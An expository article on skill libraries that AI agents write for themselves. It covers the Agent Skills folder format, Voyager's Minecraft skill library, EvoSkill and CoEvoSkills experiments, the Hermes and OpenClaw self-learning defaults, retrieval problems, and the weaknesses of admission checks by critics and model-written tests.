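# Libraries of skills and tools that AI agents write for themselves

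## What an agent-written skill library is

An agent-written skill library is a store of procedures that an AI agent writes while working and can reuse in later tasks. A procedure may be program code, plain-language instructions, or a folder containing both. Programmers do something similar when they put the solution to a problem into a function and call that function the next time they need it. In a skill library, a language model writes the procedure, and a person may or may not review it before later work depends on it.

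For example, a user asks an agent to convert a spreadsheet in Google Drive to CSV, a plain-text format with commas between the cells. The agent writes a short script, runs it and checks the output. It then saves the script in a folder with a note on when to use it. A week later, in a new conversation, the user asks for another sheet as CSV. The agent finds the note and runs the saved script instead of working out the method again.

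Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a November 2025 post from the company that makes the Claude models, describes this pattern in general terms: an agent saves working code as a reusable function, and an added instruction file turns the function into a skill. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, noted that the post came without runnable code. agent-skills.md's *MCP Code Execution Pattern* gives an example function that fetches the rows of a sheet, joins the cells of each row with commas, writes the result to disk and returns the file's path. A later run imports the function in one line. The function doesn't put quotation marks around the cells, so "Smith, John" comes out as two columns. In a throwaway script that mistake would spoil one file, but in a library it spoils a file whenever a sheet has a comma in a cell, until somebody notices.

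### The terms

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It proposes an action, such as running a command, receives the result as text, and repeats this until the task ends. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies files and context, carries out the actions and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A tool is a single operation, such as a web search or a file write, that the harness offers to the model through a fixed interface. The trajectory is the full record of one task, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. New skills are often based on trajectories. Retrieval means choosing which stored skills to give the agent for the current task.

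A skill, then, is a stored, reusable procedure. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give the notion a formal shape as a set of four parts:

S = (C, π, T, R)

- C is the applicability condition. It takes what the agent observes and its current goal, and returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if it does not. For the conversion skill: does this task need a spreadsheet as plain text?
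- π is the policy, the procedure proper. Given the observation and the history so far, it yields the next action, or a call to another skill in the library. Code, written instructions or a trained controller can all play this part.
- T is the termination condition, which marks the skill as finished, successfully or not. Here, the file is on disk or the attempt has failed.
- R is the interface: a name, the parameters and what comes back. The conversion function takes a sheet identifier and returns a path.

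Without C, nothing marks when the skill applies. Without T, a program that calls the skill cannot determine when to resume, and without R, no program can call it. The scheme also distinguishes skills from plans, episodic memories and prompt templates. A plan serves only one task. An episodic memory records what happened rather than how to act. A prompt template, which a skill may contain, is text with no condition for its use and no end point.

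Libraries in actual use follow the formula only loosely. C is usually an English sentence rather than a function, and whether the skill runs depends on how the model interprets that sentence.

### Neither new weights nor fresh code

The other way to make a procedure last is to train it into the model. A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine its output, and storing a skill doesn't change them. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, lists six things that researchers call skills, among them adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for a purpose. In Li's comparison, people can read a skill made of text or code, and can revise it without retraining anything. Neither is possible with an adapter, which also works only with a compatible base model. Written instructions carry over from one model to another. Code carries over less fully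 because the new model needs access to the same runtime, the software that executes the code.

Li describes the library as part of the agent's state. If L<sub>t</sub> is the library at time t, each addition, edit or deletion turns it into L<sub>t+1</sub>, and the agent uses the new version in later tasks. The agent's behaviour can therefore change while the model stays the same, and someone who tests only the model will miss the change.

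Most agents still write their code afresh for each task. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has debugged the same kind of error a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new, because what it worked out disappears with the context of each task. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* says that agents "don't automatically learn from repeated tasks". This repetition uses more tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers bill for. However, a mistake in throwaway code usually disappears with the code. A library saves the agent from solving the same problem twice, but it can also preserve mistakes, so it is worthwhile only if what goes into it is good.

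### The Agent Skills format

An agent could keep its skills in any form. Many products now share one, the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic designed. A skill in this format is a folder, and the only file it must contain is SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of labelled fields and continues with the instructions. Agent Skills' *Specification* makes two fields mandatory. The name may have up to 64 characters and must match the name of the folder. The description may have up to 1,024 and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. "Helps with PDFs" appears there as an example of a poor description. The instructions themselves have no set layout. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates. For the conversion skill the folder might look like this:

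```
sheet-to-csv/
├── SKILL.md
└── scripts/
    └── save-sheet-as-csv.ts
```

and SKILL.md might begin:

```
name: sheet-to-csv
description: Saves a Google Drive spreadsheet as a CSV file.
  Use when a task needs the contents of a sheet as plain text.
```

The format's main feature is that skills load in stages, which its designers call progressive disclosure. A large library would fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. So at the start of a session the harness loads only the names and descriptions, about 100 tokens per skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the body of that skill's SKILL.md file, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. Scripts and reference files stay on disk until the task needs them. For 200 skills, the names and descriptions take up about 20,000 tokens, whereas loading every body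 at the recommended limit would take a million.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a session in which Claude uses one such skill, for PDF documents. Claude receives the user's message along with the descriptions of all installed skills. It runs a command to read the PDF skill's SKILL.md, which mentions a second file on filling in forms. Claude reads that file too because the task involves a form. The skill's folder also has a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. Claude can run this script without loading the script or the PDF into the context window.

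Because skills load in stages, the agent has only a skill's description to go on until it opens the skill. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) stresses that selection by description is probabilistic. No compiler confirms that the right skill ran, and a badly described skill fails silently because the agent passes it over, or loads it and then ignores it. A user can keep the agent from passing over a skill by calling it by name. If a step must happen every time, Destefanis recommends a hook instead, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed event whatever the model decides. A developer can test a script inside a skill like any other code. The instructions around the script have no effect until a model reads them, so testing them always means testing how a particular model responds to them.

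### Three origins in one folder

People write some of the skills in a library by hand, the agent writes others, and some come from third parties through a public registry or someone else's code repository. One folder often holds all of these. *Skills System*, Nous Research's documentation for the Hermes agent, describes a single main directory for the skills installed with the program, those the user adds from an online hub, and those the agent creates. The agent can modify or delete any of them. Users can also point Hermes at other folders, such as one shared by a team, and the agent can change the skills there too unless file permissions prevent it.

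A single skill often has mixed authorship too. In Hermes, a user can give the /learn command a manual, a web page or the job that the user and agent have just finished, and the agent writes the skill. The person chose the subject and perhaps supplied every step, but the agent wrote the text, so the skill counts as agent-written for the purpose of checking it. Anthropic likewise advises people working with Claude to have it record successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic tells users to run a ready-made command, /run-skill-generator, once per project and again when the build or launch process changes.

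The mixing is hard to avoid because a SKILL.md file has the same form whoever wrote it, and the harness loads it the same way. The specification has an optional field for extra data, and its example gives an author and a version, but a skill with neither is valid. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected 138,133 public SKILL.md files from 20,556 repositories and found explicit signs of AI generation in at least 14.4 per cent of them. They call this a conservative lower bound, since many generated files have no such signs. Many of the files also seemed to come from a single task or conversation, though their owners had published them for general use. People can therefore install a skill that an agent wrote for its own use and may have no way of telling that no person wrote it.

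### From 2023 to 2026

Older work on cognitive architectures and reinforcement learning also stored procedures, but libraries of executable code written by language models date from 2023, with Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, and LATM, a system in which a model made its own Python tools. Li's survey includes two papers from 2023, none from 2024, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Anthropic launched its skill format in October 2025 with *Introducing Claude Skills* and released it as an open standard on 18 December. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of its coding agent Codex by 20 December, as Willison (2025) recorded, and by June 2026 the standard's site, Agent Skills, listed 37 products, including Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's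 Gemini CLI. In August 2026 Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel backed a common package, Agent Plugins, that bundles such skills with connections to outside data and tools. It leaves permissions and trust to each product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and four rivals just agreed on one standard for AI agents*.

Anthropic presented the format chiefly as a way for people to pass on what they know. Near the end of its 2025 engineering post, under future plans, it said it hoped to let agents "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own". As of July 2026, the post's only update was a December note on the open standard, and the passage about agents had not changed. Hermes, however, already creates and edits skills. Evaluation is harder, because an agent that misjudged its work on a task may also misjudge the skill it draws from that work.

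### The life of a skill

The surveys divide a skill's life differently. Jiang and colleagues count seven stages, from the discovery of a recurring task to evaluation and update, and they place evaluation after the skill has gone into use. Li counts eight and puts a stage of verification and admission before storage. The difference matters in practice, because a library without that earlier stage learns of a bad skill only from the tasks it damages. Neither list gives removal a stage of its own. For the conversion skill, the whole course would run as follows:

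1. Written. The agent draws the script and the note out of the trajectory of the first task.
2. Checked. Before the skill enters the library it must pass an admission check, which can be a test or a judgement by a model or a person. A trial sheet with a comma in one cell would have exposed the flaw.
3. Stored. The folder goes into the library with its name and description, and ideally with a record of where it came from.
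4. Retrieved. A later task matches the description, and the agent loads the skill and runs it. This step may repeat hundreds of times.
5. Revised. A user complains about names split over two columns, and the agent or a person adds the missing quotation marks. The new version then needs a check of its own, since a repair can break something that used to work.
6. Removed. Google changes the interface that the script relies on, or the harness gains an export tool that does the job better, and someone has to notice and take the old skill out.

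## How agents write, store and retrieve skills

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that writes, checks, stores and retrieves its own skills without human help. The agent uses GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Minecraft has no set goal, and players gather materials to make better tools, progressing from wood to stone, iron and diamond. The harness gives GPT-4 a text description of the character's surroundings and belongings instead of an image of the screen, and GPT-4 responds with a JavaScript program that controls the character. GPT-4's weights do not change, so Voyager keeps a procedure it has worked out only if it saves it in its skill library.

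### How Voyager makes a skill

Each cycle begins with a GPT-4 call that Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. The prompt states the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, and lists what the character carries, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed so far. GPT-4 replies with one short task, such as crafting a stone shovel. The prompt rules out tasks like placing four torches, because the text description would not show whether the torches were in place. The library therefore consists mostly of skills whose success shows in the character's status or inventory, with few for building.

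A second GPT-4 call writes the program. Its prompt contains the character's state, a set of ready-made control functions, some stored skills that might help, and advice to keep the function generic because later functions will build on it. Wang and colleagues publish an example in which GPT-4 writes `craftStoneShovelWithTable`. A stone shovel needs cobblestone and two sticks, and sticks are made from planks, which are made from logs. The first attempt fails, and the game returns messages that the shovel needs two more sticks and the sticks need two more planks. GPT-4's next version counts the planks and, if there are fewer than two, cuts an acacia log and makes some.

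Other mistakes cause JavaScript interpreter errors. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft, the error message included the item's name, and the next version of the code crafted a wooden axe instead.

After each run, a separate GPT-4 call acts as critic. It receives the task and the character's current state but not the program, so a shovel in the inventory counts as success even if the code that produced it is clumsy. If the critic judges that the attempt failed, it adds a suggestion for the next round. It can be wrong, as in a case Wang and colleagues mention where it did not accept spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. After four rounds without success, the harness lists the task as failed, and the curriculum may propose it again later.

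When the critic accepts the result, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a description of the program. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The library stores the program under this embedding.

To find skills for a new task, GPT-3.5 first drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The harness combines this draft with the latest feedback from the game, embeds the combined text, and adds the five programs with the nearest embeddings to GPT-4's prompt. A new function can then call a retrieved program, such as one for making a shovel, or reuse its check for materials. The harness repeats this search every round, so an error message about missing planks can bring up a program for making planks that the first search missed.

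### What the library contributed

Wang and colleagues measured progress in prompting iterations, each of which is one round of writing and running code. With the library, Voyager took an average of 6 iterations to make its first wooden tool, 11 to make its first stone tool and 21 to make its first iron tool. A version without the library took 7, 9 and 29, so it was faster at the stone level. Each version ran only three times, and the margins on the two iron figures are 7 and 11 iterations, so the gap of 8 between them could easily be chance.

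One of the three runs with the library reached diamond tools, after 102 iterations, and none of the three without it did so within the 160-iteration limit. This is also weak evidence, because even if the library made no difference, a single success among the six runs would have a 50% chance of being in the library group.

The paper's best-known figure, that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than earlier methods, depends very little on the library. The comparison is with AutoGPT, an agent program that splits a goal into subgoals. AutoGPT needed 92 iterations, while Voyager without its library needed 7, so it was still about 13 times faster.

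Voyager also relied heavily on parts of its design other than the skill library. It discovered 93 per cent fewer items when a random order of tasks replaced the curriculum, and 73 per cent fewer without the critic, which Wang and colleagues call self-verification. Without the library, discovery levelled off in the later stages. One would expect a library to matter then, since an agent that has just started has no skills to reuse.

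Wang and colleagues also tested whether the skills worked in a new world. They placed the character there with an empty inventory and set four tasks that Voyager had not encountered. Each method had three attempts per task and up to 50 iterations per attempt. The table gives the average number of iterations, with the number of successful attempts in brackets.

| Task | Voyager with library | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | AutoGPT alone |
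|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |

This experiment is better evidence for the library than the first, because Voyager did better with the library on all four tasks. The library mostly saved time, reducing the number of iterations by 22 to 47 per cent depending on the task. Voyager succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts with it and 11 of 12 without it. AutoGPT went from no successes to 4 in 12 when it was given the library, so the stored programs were of some use to an agent that had not written them, although both agents ran on GPT-4. Even with the library, AutoGPT did far worse than Voyager did without one.

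### Other material for a skill

Voyager's library takes in programs only from successful attempts. Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill*, start from failures instead. Their system uses three agents, all running in Claude Code on Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, and repeats the following steps:

1. The executor answers a batch of training questions with the skills it has so far. The harness collects the answers that score below a threshold.
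2. The proposer reads the trajectories behind these failures alongside the correct answers. It also has a log of earlier proposals and what each did to the score. It then describes, in words, a new skill or a change to an existing one.
3. The skill-builder turns the proposal into a folder with a SKILL.md file and, where useful, scripts.
4. The harness tests the executor with the new folder on a separate set of validation questions. It keeps a short list of the best-scoring versions, and the new version enters if it beats the weakest of them.

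As an exception to the last step, the published algorithm adds any new version to the short list while the list has free places, even if that version scores worse than the one it came from. At the end, the algorithm returns only the highest-scoring version.

The main test was OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions on about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. The proposer found that the executor sometimes read a number from a neighbouring cell or confused two similar quantities. The resulting skill is a procedure for checking every number the executor takes from a table.

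Exact-match accuracy on OfficeQA rose from 60.6 per cent to 63.4 with 12 training questions, 65.8 with 24 and 64.5 with 36. Merging the skills from separate runs gave about 68 per cent. On SealQA, a set of questions for which web searches return conflicting or misleading results, accuracy rose from 26.6 to 38.7 per cent. One skill from the SealQA run requires the agent to search exhaustively before it commits to an answer. When Alzubi and colleagues tried this skill unchanged on 128 questions from another benchmark, BrowseComp, accuracy rose from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent, a gain of about seven questions.

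Alzubi and colleagues evaluated each OfficeQA configuration only once. Their method used just 17 OfficeQA validation questions to choose which skills to keep, so one more right answer could raise a version's score by almost six percentage points, and a lucky guess could lead the method to keep a useless skill. The method also needs the correct answers, which an agent working for a user seldom has. That agent has to learn from complaints, error messages and its own judgment of how well it did.

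*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts skills by whether their material comes from human expertise, past runs, the demands of the task at hand, or existing documents. Past runs, which both Voyager and EvoSkill use, have received the most research. Hermes can write skills from documents. According to Nous Research, a user can point the /learn command at a whole book, and the agent writes a short SKILL.md with the central ideas and an index, plus a separate file for each chapter or topic.

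EvoSkill's skill-builder starts with a meta-skill, a set of instructions on how to write good skills. Anthropic's skill-creator gives similar help to developers who want an agent to draft a skill for them. Anthropic also recommends that developers start by running the agent on representative tasks to see where it struggles. They then write skills for those gaps, a procedure much like the one EvoSkill automates.

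### Which agents save skills on their own

In some products, the agent saves skills without the user asking. Hermes has standing instructions to save any non-trivial procedure it may need again. According to Nous Research, in practice this covers procedures with several steps, tasks in which the agent hit dead ends before finding a solution, and cases where the user corrected its approach. Hermes can also write skills during a background review after a conversation turn.

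By default, the agent can create, edit and delete skills without anyone's approval. The `write_approval` setting holds each change until a person has reviewed it. Nous Research suggests turning it on for small models that misjudge what they have learned, for secure environments, or for users who want to watch what the agent teaches itself.

OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves and can reach through chat services, works similarly. According to its *Skill Workshop*, the agent saves a procedure after hard work with several steps, and corrects a skill that has misled it. After ten model iterations in a conversation, a background review looks for anything else worth keeping. Changes apply immediately, but OpenClaw first saves the previous version, which the user can restore by saying "undo". Before a skill goes live, the software checks its form and scans it for passwords and dangerous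 patterns, but none of the checks OpenClaw lists tries out the procedure.

This default is the opposite of OpenClaw's earlier one. OpenClaw at first labelled the feature experimental, left it off, and recommended that users start with manual approval. In a later version of *Self-learning*, automatic learning was still off by default, and only a step called "apply" could turn a proposal into a live skill.

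The blog post that presented the feature, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, explained this caution by saying that a bad skill can cause the same mistake in every later task that uses it, whereas a user can ignore one bad answer. A proposal therefore stayed in a file called PROPOSAL.md, which the agent would not run until someone accepted it.

The current version keeps this arrangement as an optional "propose" mode, in which background reviews save drafts that the agent doesn't load until the user approves them. Even in this mode, the agent can still write a live skill directly when a user asks for one. The reasoning in the blog post applies equally to the old and new defaults, but under the new one, a user who relies on undo has to notice the change, or its consequences, after the skill is already in use.

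The developers of both agents also try to control what goes into a skill. OpenClaw keeps facts about the user in a separate memory, and puts knowledge about one codebase in that codebase's own documentation. Nous Research wants skills to contain "lessons, not logs", meaning a general rule with a brief reason, without dates, ticket numbers or an account of how the agent learned it. An automatic checker in Hermes warns about skills that read like incident reports, but doesn't block them.

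### Finding the right skill

Voyager could tolerate a poor search result. A run of 160 iterations could produce at most 160 skills to search, and if one of the five retrieved programs was unsuitable, GPT-4 could leave it out of the new function, which Voyager then tested in the game. With the Agent Skills format, the model chooses a skill from a list of names and descriptions, opens it and follows it. If it chooses the wrong skill, it applies the wrong instructions directly to the task.

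A library can easily accumulate skills with similar descriptions. For example, an agent might overlook its sheet-to-csv skill, work out the conversion again and save it as export-sheet-data. If the user later notices that names with commas are splitting over two columns and has the agent fix one of the scripts, the agent may still load the unfixed one the next month.

Products have some defences against this. When an OpenClaw agent creates a skill, the software shows it the agent's other learned skills so that it can merge duplicates. Nous Research describes a periodic review in Hermes in which a model can combine overlapping skills. Both defences depend on a model recognising that two descriptions mean the same thing, which the agent already failed to do when it overlooked the first skill. Identical names are easier to handle. When two different skills in one Hermes folder share a name,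 the harness asks for the full path instead of choosing one.

Zhang and colleagues found that 52.3 per cent of the public SKILL.md files they collected had descriptions with no guidance on when to use the skill, and 67.0 per cent had at least one fault that could hinder selection, such as a description that was missing, too short or too long. To test how much these faults matter, they created a query for each of 20,000 sampled skills and ran a keyword search over the descriptions. When they based the queries on repository metadata, the search ranked the right skill first for 88.5 per cent of skills with sound descriptions and 82.6 per cent of those with faulty ones.

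Those figures fell to 26.7 and 24.3 per cent when the queries came only from a skill's name or file path. The wording of the query mattered much more than the faults did. A user who asks for "the numbers from that Google file", for example, may never mention a spreadsheet or CSV. Real products would probably do better, because a language model can recognise a paraphrase that keyword search misses. Zhang and colleagues chose keyword search as a simple test and do not claim that it mirrors how Claude Code or Cursor selects skills. The test also measures only whether the search finds a skill, not whether the skill is useful.

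There is less evidence about how well models choose from very large libraries. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yujian Liu and others, in which the benefit of skills became fragile once agents had to find them among 34,000 real skills. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Song and others that attributes failures in larger libraries partly to choosing the wrong skill during a task, and not only to the space that descriptions take up in the context window. If that is right, a larger context window would not solve the problem.

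A skill can also match the topic of a task and still not fit its conditions. For example, the version of Voyager's shovel program that Wang and colleagues print counts only acacia planks and cuts only acacia logs. It works where acacia trees grow, but a character with a bag full of oak planks would go looking for an acacia tree, even though the recipe accepts oak. The printed code is one step in a repair, and GPT-4 may have generalised it later. But the critic would not have caught the problem, because it checks for a shovel and the run produced one. The description, "crafts a stone shovel", would not help either, because it does not mention which wood the program needs.

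Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of leftover in public skills. Some name a particular AI model, contain a path that exists on only one platform, or use a command such as `pbcopy`, which copies text to the clipboard on a Mac and doesn't exist on Windows. Among files with explicit signs of AI generation, 12.8 per cent had such a defect, compared with 4.6 per cent of the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that many people solve a problem in conversation with an agent and then save the result, including its local details. The files with signs of AI generation are not a random sample of what AI systems write, so the comparison does not show that agents write less portable skills than people do.

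Hermes lets a skill's author state some conditions that the harness can check. A SKILL.md file can list the operating systems the skill works on or the tools it needs, and Hermes hides the skill when those conditions are not met. Hermes can also show a skill only as a fallback. For instance, the built-in DuckDuckGo search skill appears only when the normal web tools are unavailable.

These fields bring the applicability condition closer to its formal definition, but they cover only information available to the harness before the task begins. For example, no field specifies "sheets without commas in the cells". The agent that saved the conversion skill could have put that limit in the description only if it had known about it.

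### Code and instructions

Voyager's skills were programs, while most skills in the newer format consist largely of instructions. Zhou and colleagues classify skills by whether the main instruction file comes with further text, executable code, or both.

Skills stored as code have the advantage of doing the same thing each time. They can also be more efficient. Anthropic gives the example of sorting a list, which takes far more computation when a model writes out the sorted version word by word than when a program does it. Code skills can call one another, too. A program for making an iron pickaxe can call the program for making sticks in a single line, and its author need not know how that program works. But Zhou and colleagues note that a code library needs the ordinary upkeep of software, including managing versions, tests and the other packages the code depends on. A script also does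 only what its author foresaw. For example, the sheet-to-csv script cannot drop the other forty columns on its own when a user wants only three.

An agent that reads instructions can skip a step that doesn't apply, deal with an unexpected file format, or stop and ask. But the same instructions may lead to different actions from one run to the next, and even their layout can change what the agent does.

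Chen and colleagues used 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark for measuring what skills contribute, to test how a skill's layout affects an agent's performance. For each task, they had a model put the existing skill into a single file, then reorganise the same content as a short SKILL.md with supporting files. They checked automatically that both versions contained the same knowledge, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. The agent then attempted each task five times with each version.

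With the split version, the agent opened 3.85 different parts of the skill per attempt, against 1.18 with the single file. Some of that increase is automatic, because a single file has little else to open. The number of times the agent visibly used something from the skill, for example to write code or correct an error, is more informative. It rose from 1.33 to 3.92 per attempt, although a language model helped count. Results improved much less, with 17 more successes in 410 attempts, or 4.1 percentage points.

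Splitting the skill helped most when the supporting files guided the agent in doing, checking or repairing the work. It helped less when success depended on an exact output format or a numerical threshold. Such details are good candidates for a script, which applies the same threshold on every run.

OpenClaw now reorganises skills in this way on its own. Once a day it takes one learned skill whose main text exceeds 12 kilobytes and has a model move the sections that only some tasks need into separate files. A second model call compares the old and new versions and checks, among other things, whether any rules were moved to a file the agent would not open when they apply. If a problem remains after one repair attempt, OpenClaw keeps the original skill.

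Many skills, including the sheet-to-csv folder, combine a script for the mechanical part with instructions for when and how to run it. Zhou and colleagues regard these hybrids as the hardest to keep consistent, because the text, the code and the links between them all have to agree. If the agent changes the script to write one file per sheet but doesn't update the instructions, which still describe a single returned path, the script will still pass its own tests. An agent that follows the instructions will then pick up only the first file.

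## Checking a skill before it is stored

An admission check decides whether a skill an agent has just written may enter the library. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, write the check as a function V that returns 1 if the skill may enter and 0 if it may not. V = 1 means only that the skill passed its library's check, which can be anything from a single run of the code to a logical proof, so their description of V as a guarantee against new errors and security holes is too strong.

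### Running the code

The easiest check is to run the code and see whether it finishes without an error. In Voyager, this stopped programs that referred to items Minecraft doesn't have, such as an acacia axe.

Software can find some mistakes in a skill without running it. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores a website and saves what it learns as Python functions that operate a browser. Before the agent tests a new function, a program scans the code for mistakes that language models often make, and the model rewrites the function if the scan finds one. One such mistake is writing a function that takes an item's internal ID number as input, which means nothing to a person, instead of the item's name.

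A clean run shows that the commands exist and that nothing crashed on one input, but the result can still be wrong. For example, the sheet-to-csv script finishes without an error on a sheet that contains "Smith, John" but writes an incorrect file.

### Asking a critic

Voyager uses a model as a critic to judge the result. Wang and colleagues chose a model because the curriculum keeps producing new tasks, and they would otherwise have had to program a success test for each one by hand. Badhe and colleagues' table of 19 systems lists Voyager's check as a unit test, which contradicts Voyager's own paper. A unit test compares the output with a fixed expected result, and anyone can read it to see what it covers, whereas Voyager relies only on a model's judgment of one outcome.

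SkillWeaver gives its critic more information than Voyager does, whose critic sees only what the character ended up with. SkillWeaver's critic receives the task, the agent's actions with screenshots, the output of the code and the visible changes to the website, so it can detect, for example, that the agent typed a colour into the wrong box.

One success, as judged by either critic, does not show whether the procedure will work again. Zhou and colleagues describe keeping only successful trajectories as a form of quality control, with Voyager as the standard example, but the check is weak. A skill that works on half of all tasks has a 50 per cent chance of passing a single trial. If a skill fails on a fraction f of tasks, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably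 plausible after n successes in a row. After one success that rate is 95 per cent, after ten it is 26 per cent, and it takes 59 successes to bring it down to 5 per cent.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials resemble later tasks. The first success comes from the task the agent wrote the skill for, so the skill fits that task's details whether or not they matter elsewhere. Testing it on ten more spreadsheets from the same user, none with a comma in a cell, would add little evidence that it works on other spreadsheets.

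Written instructions pose a further problem, because an agent can notice a wrong step, work around it and finish the task. The critic will then approve the skill despite the error.

### Tests that a model writes

SkillWeaver adds a stage of testing and debugging, which Zheng and colleagues call skill honing. If a function needs no input beyond the web page, the harness runs it. If it needs other input, a language model makes up suitable values. When a run goes wrong, the model revises the function using the error messages and the critic's verdict.

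One of the resulting functions identifies pills on Drugs.com by their imprint, colour and shape. According to its notes, an earlier version failed because several elements on the page matched its description of the "Search" button. The agent fixed this by making the description more precise.

Made-up inputs test a skill on more than its original task, but they don't come with correct outputs to compare against. If a model invented a second sheet for the CSV script, the script would again produce a file without an error, but checking that file would still require knowing what it should contain.

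Zheng and colleagues let the agent explore each website for 160 iterations, and in each one it either attempted a proposed skill or tested an existing one. With the finished library, the success rate of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 22.6 to 29.8 per cent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites. The smaller GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 9.2 to 14.1 per cent when it used functions that GPT-4o had written. On 57 tasks on four live websites, GPT-4o's rate rose from 40.2 to 56.2 per cent, a gain of about nine tasks.

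The main experiments measure the effect of the whole procedure. They don't compare libraries built with and without honing, so they can't show how much of these gains came from the tests.

Testing a function also doesn't show whether the agent will call it correctly, so a task can fail even if the function passes every sensible test. When GPT-4o searched a recipe website for cookies without nuts, it picked the right search function but passed it the text "chocolate chip, -nuts", and the search found nothing.

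For skills made of instructions, testers must first decide what to test. *Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether a set of tests is adequate. A language model lists every rule in the skill's text that has an observable effect, and people check and correct the list. One such rule is that the agent must use Excel formulas for calculated values instead of computing them in Python and pasting in the results. The list leaves out sentences that only explain why the skill is useful. Testers can then see which rules the tests don't cover. However, the list contains only rules the skill already includes. If whoever wrote sheet-to-csv didn't think of commas, the list will have no rule about them, and tests that cover every rule will still miss the fault.

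### A verifier in a separate session

A model can also write tests that check the output against specific requirements. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such tests. One session of a model, the generator, writes a skill for a task and runs it. Another session of the same model, the surrogate verifier, receives the task, the input data and the output, but not the skill or the generator's reasoning. It writes a script of checks that the output must pass.

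If a check fails, the verifier gives the likely cause and a suggested correction, and the generator revises the skill. Once every check passes, the harness runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's own tests, which neither session has access to. The generator receives only a pass or fail result. If the skill fails, the verifier writes stricter checks and the cycle repeats. For each task, the system allows up to 15 repairs prompted by the verifier and up to five rounds of hidden tests.

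Zhang, Fan and colleagues ran this on 85 tasks from SkillsBench with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

| Condition | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6 |
| Background documents only | 42.4 |
| Skill revised after hidden tests, no verifier | 41.1 |
| Skills written by people | 53.5 |
| Full system | 71.1 |

The verifier appears to account for most of the gain. Without it, the generator could revise its skill up to five times but was told only that the hidden tests had failed, and it did no better than an agent that just read the background documents. With the verifier, it also received an explanation of what went wrong, which it could use to fix the skill. The scores of 42.4 and 41.1 come from single runs, so the small difference between them is not meaningful, but the gap to 71.1 is large.

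However, the 71.1 per cent figure is a poor guide to how such skills would do on new work. The system wrote each skill for one task and was scored on that same task, after receiving up to five verdicts from the hidden tests used for scoring. An agent working for a user has no hidden tests and would have to rely on the verifier alone.

The paper's averages allow a rough estimate of how often the verifier accepted work that the hidden tests rejected. The hidden tests ran only after the verifier had passed everything, an average of 2.4 times per task, or about 204 times in all. Only 75 tasks ended with a full pass, so the hidden tests rejected the work in about 129 of the 204 runs, or 63 per cent. Difficult tasks count several times in this figure, so the rate would be lower for a typical first attempt. Still, the verifier was more useful in this experiment for helping the generator repair skills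 than for deciding when they were finished.

### When the author and the tester make the same mistake

One of the 85 tasks shows how a wrong answer can get past such a verifier. The agent had to find how long a planet takes to orbit its star from the dips in the star's brightness as the planet passes in front of it. The generator's skill used a standard method that treats each dip as a box shape. The verifier ran the same method and accepted any answer within 1 per cent of its own result. All 15 of its checks passed, but the skill failed one of the four hidden tests because its answer wasn't precise enough. Zhang, Fan and colleagues say that the verifier could not have inferred the required precision, though their description of the task asks for a period accurate to five decimal places.

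Repeating a calculation is a good way to find slips, but it can't reveal the limits of a method that both calculations use. Similarly, a test can't reveal an oversight in a script if the model made the same oversight when writing the test. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of forgetting that cells can contain commas when it writes a conversion script, and the same chance when it writes the test. If the two lapses are independent, the model forgets both times in only one case in 25, and the test catches 80 per cent of the faulty scripts. If whatever makes the model forget commas in the script also makes it forget them in the test, the test catches none, and one script in five enters the library with the fault.

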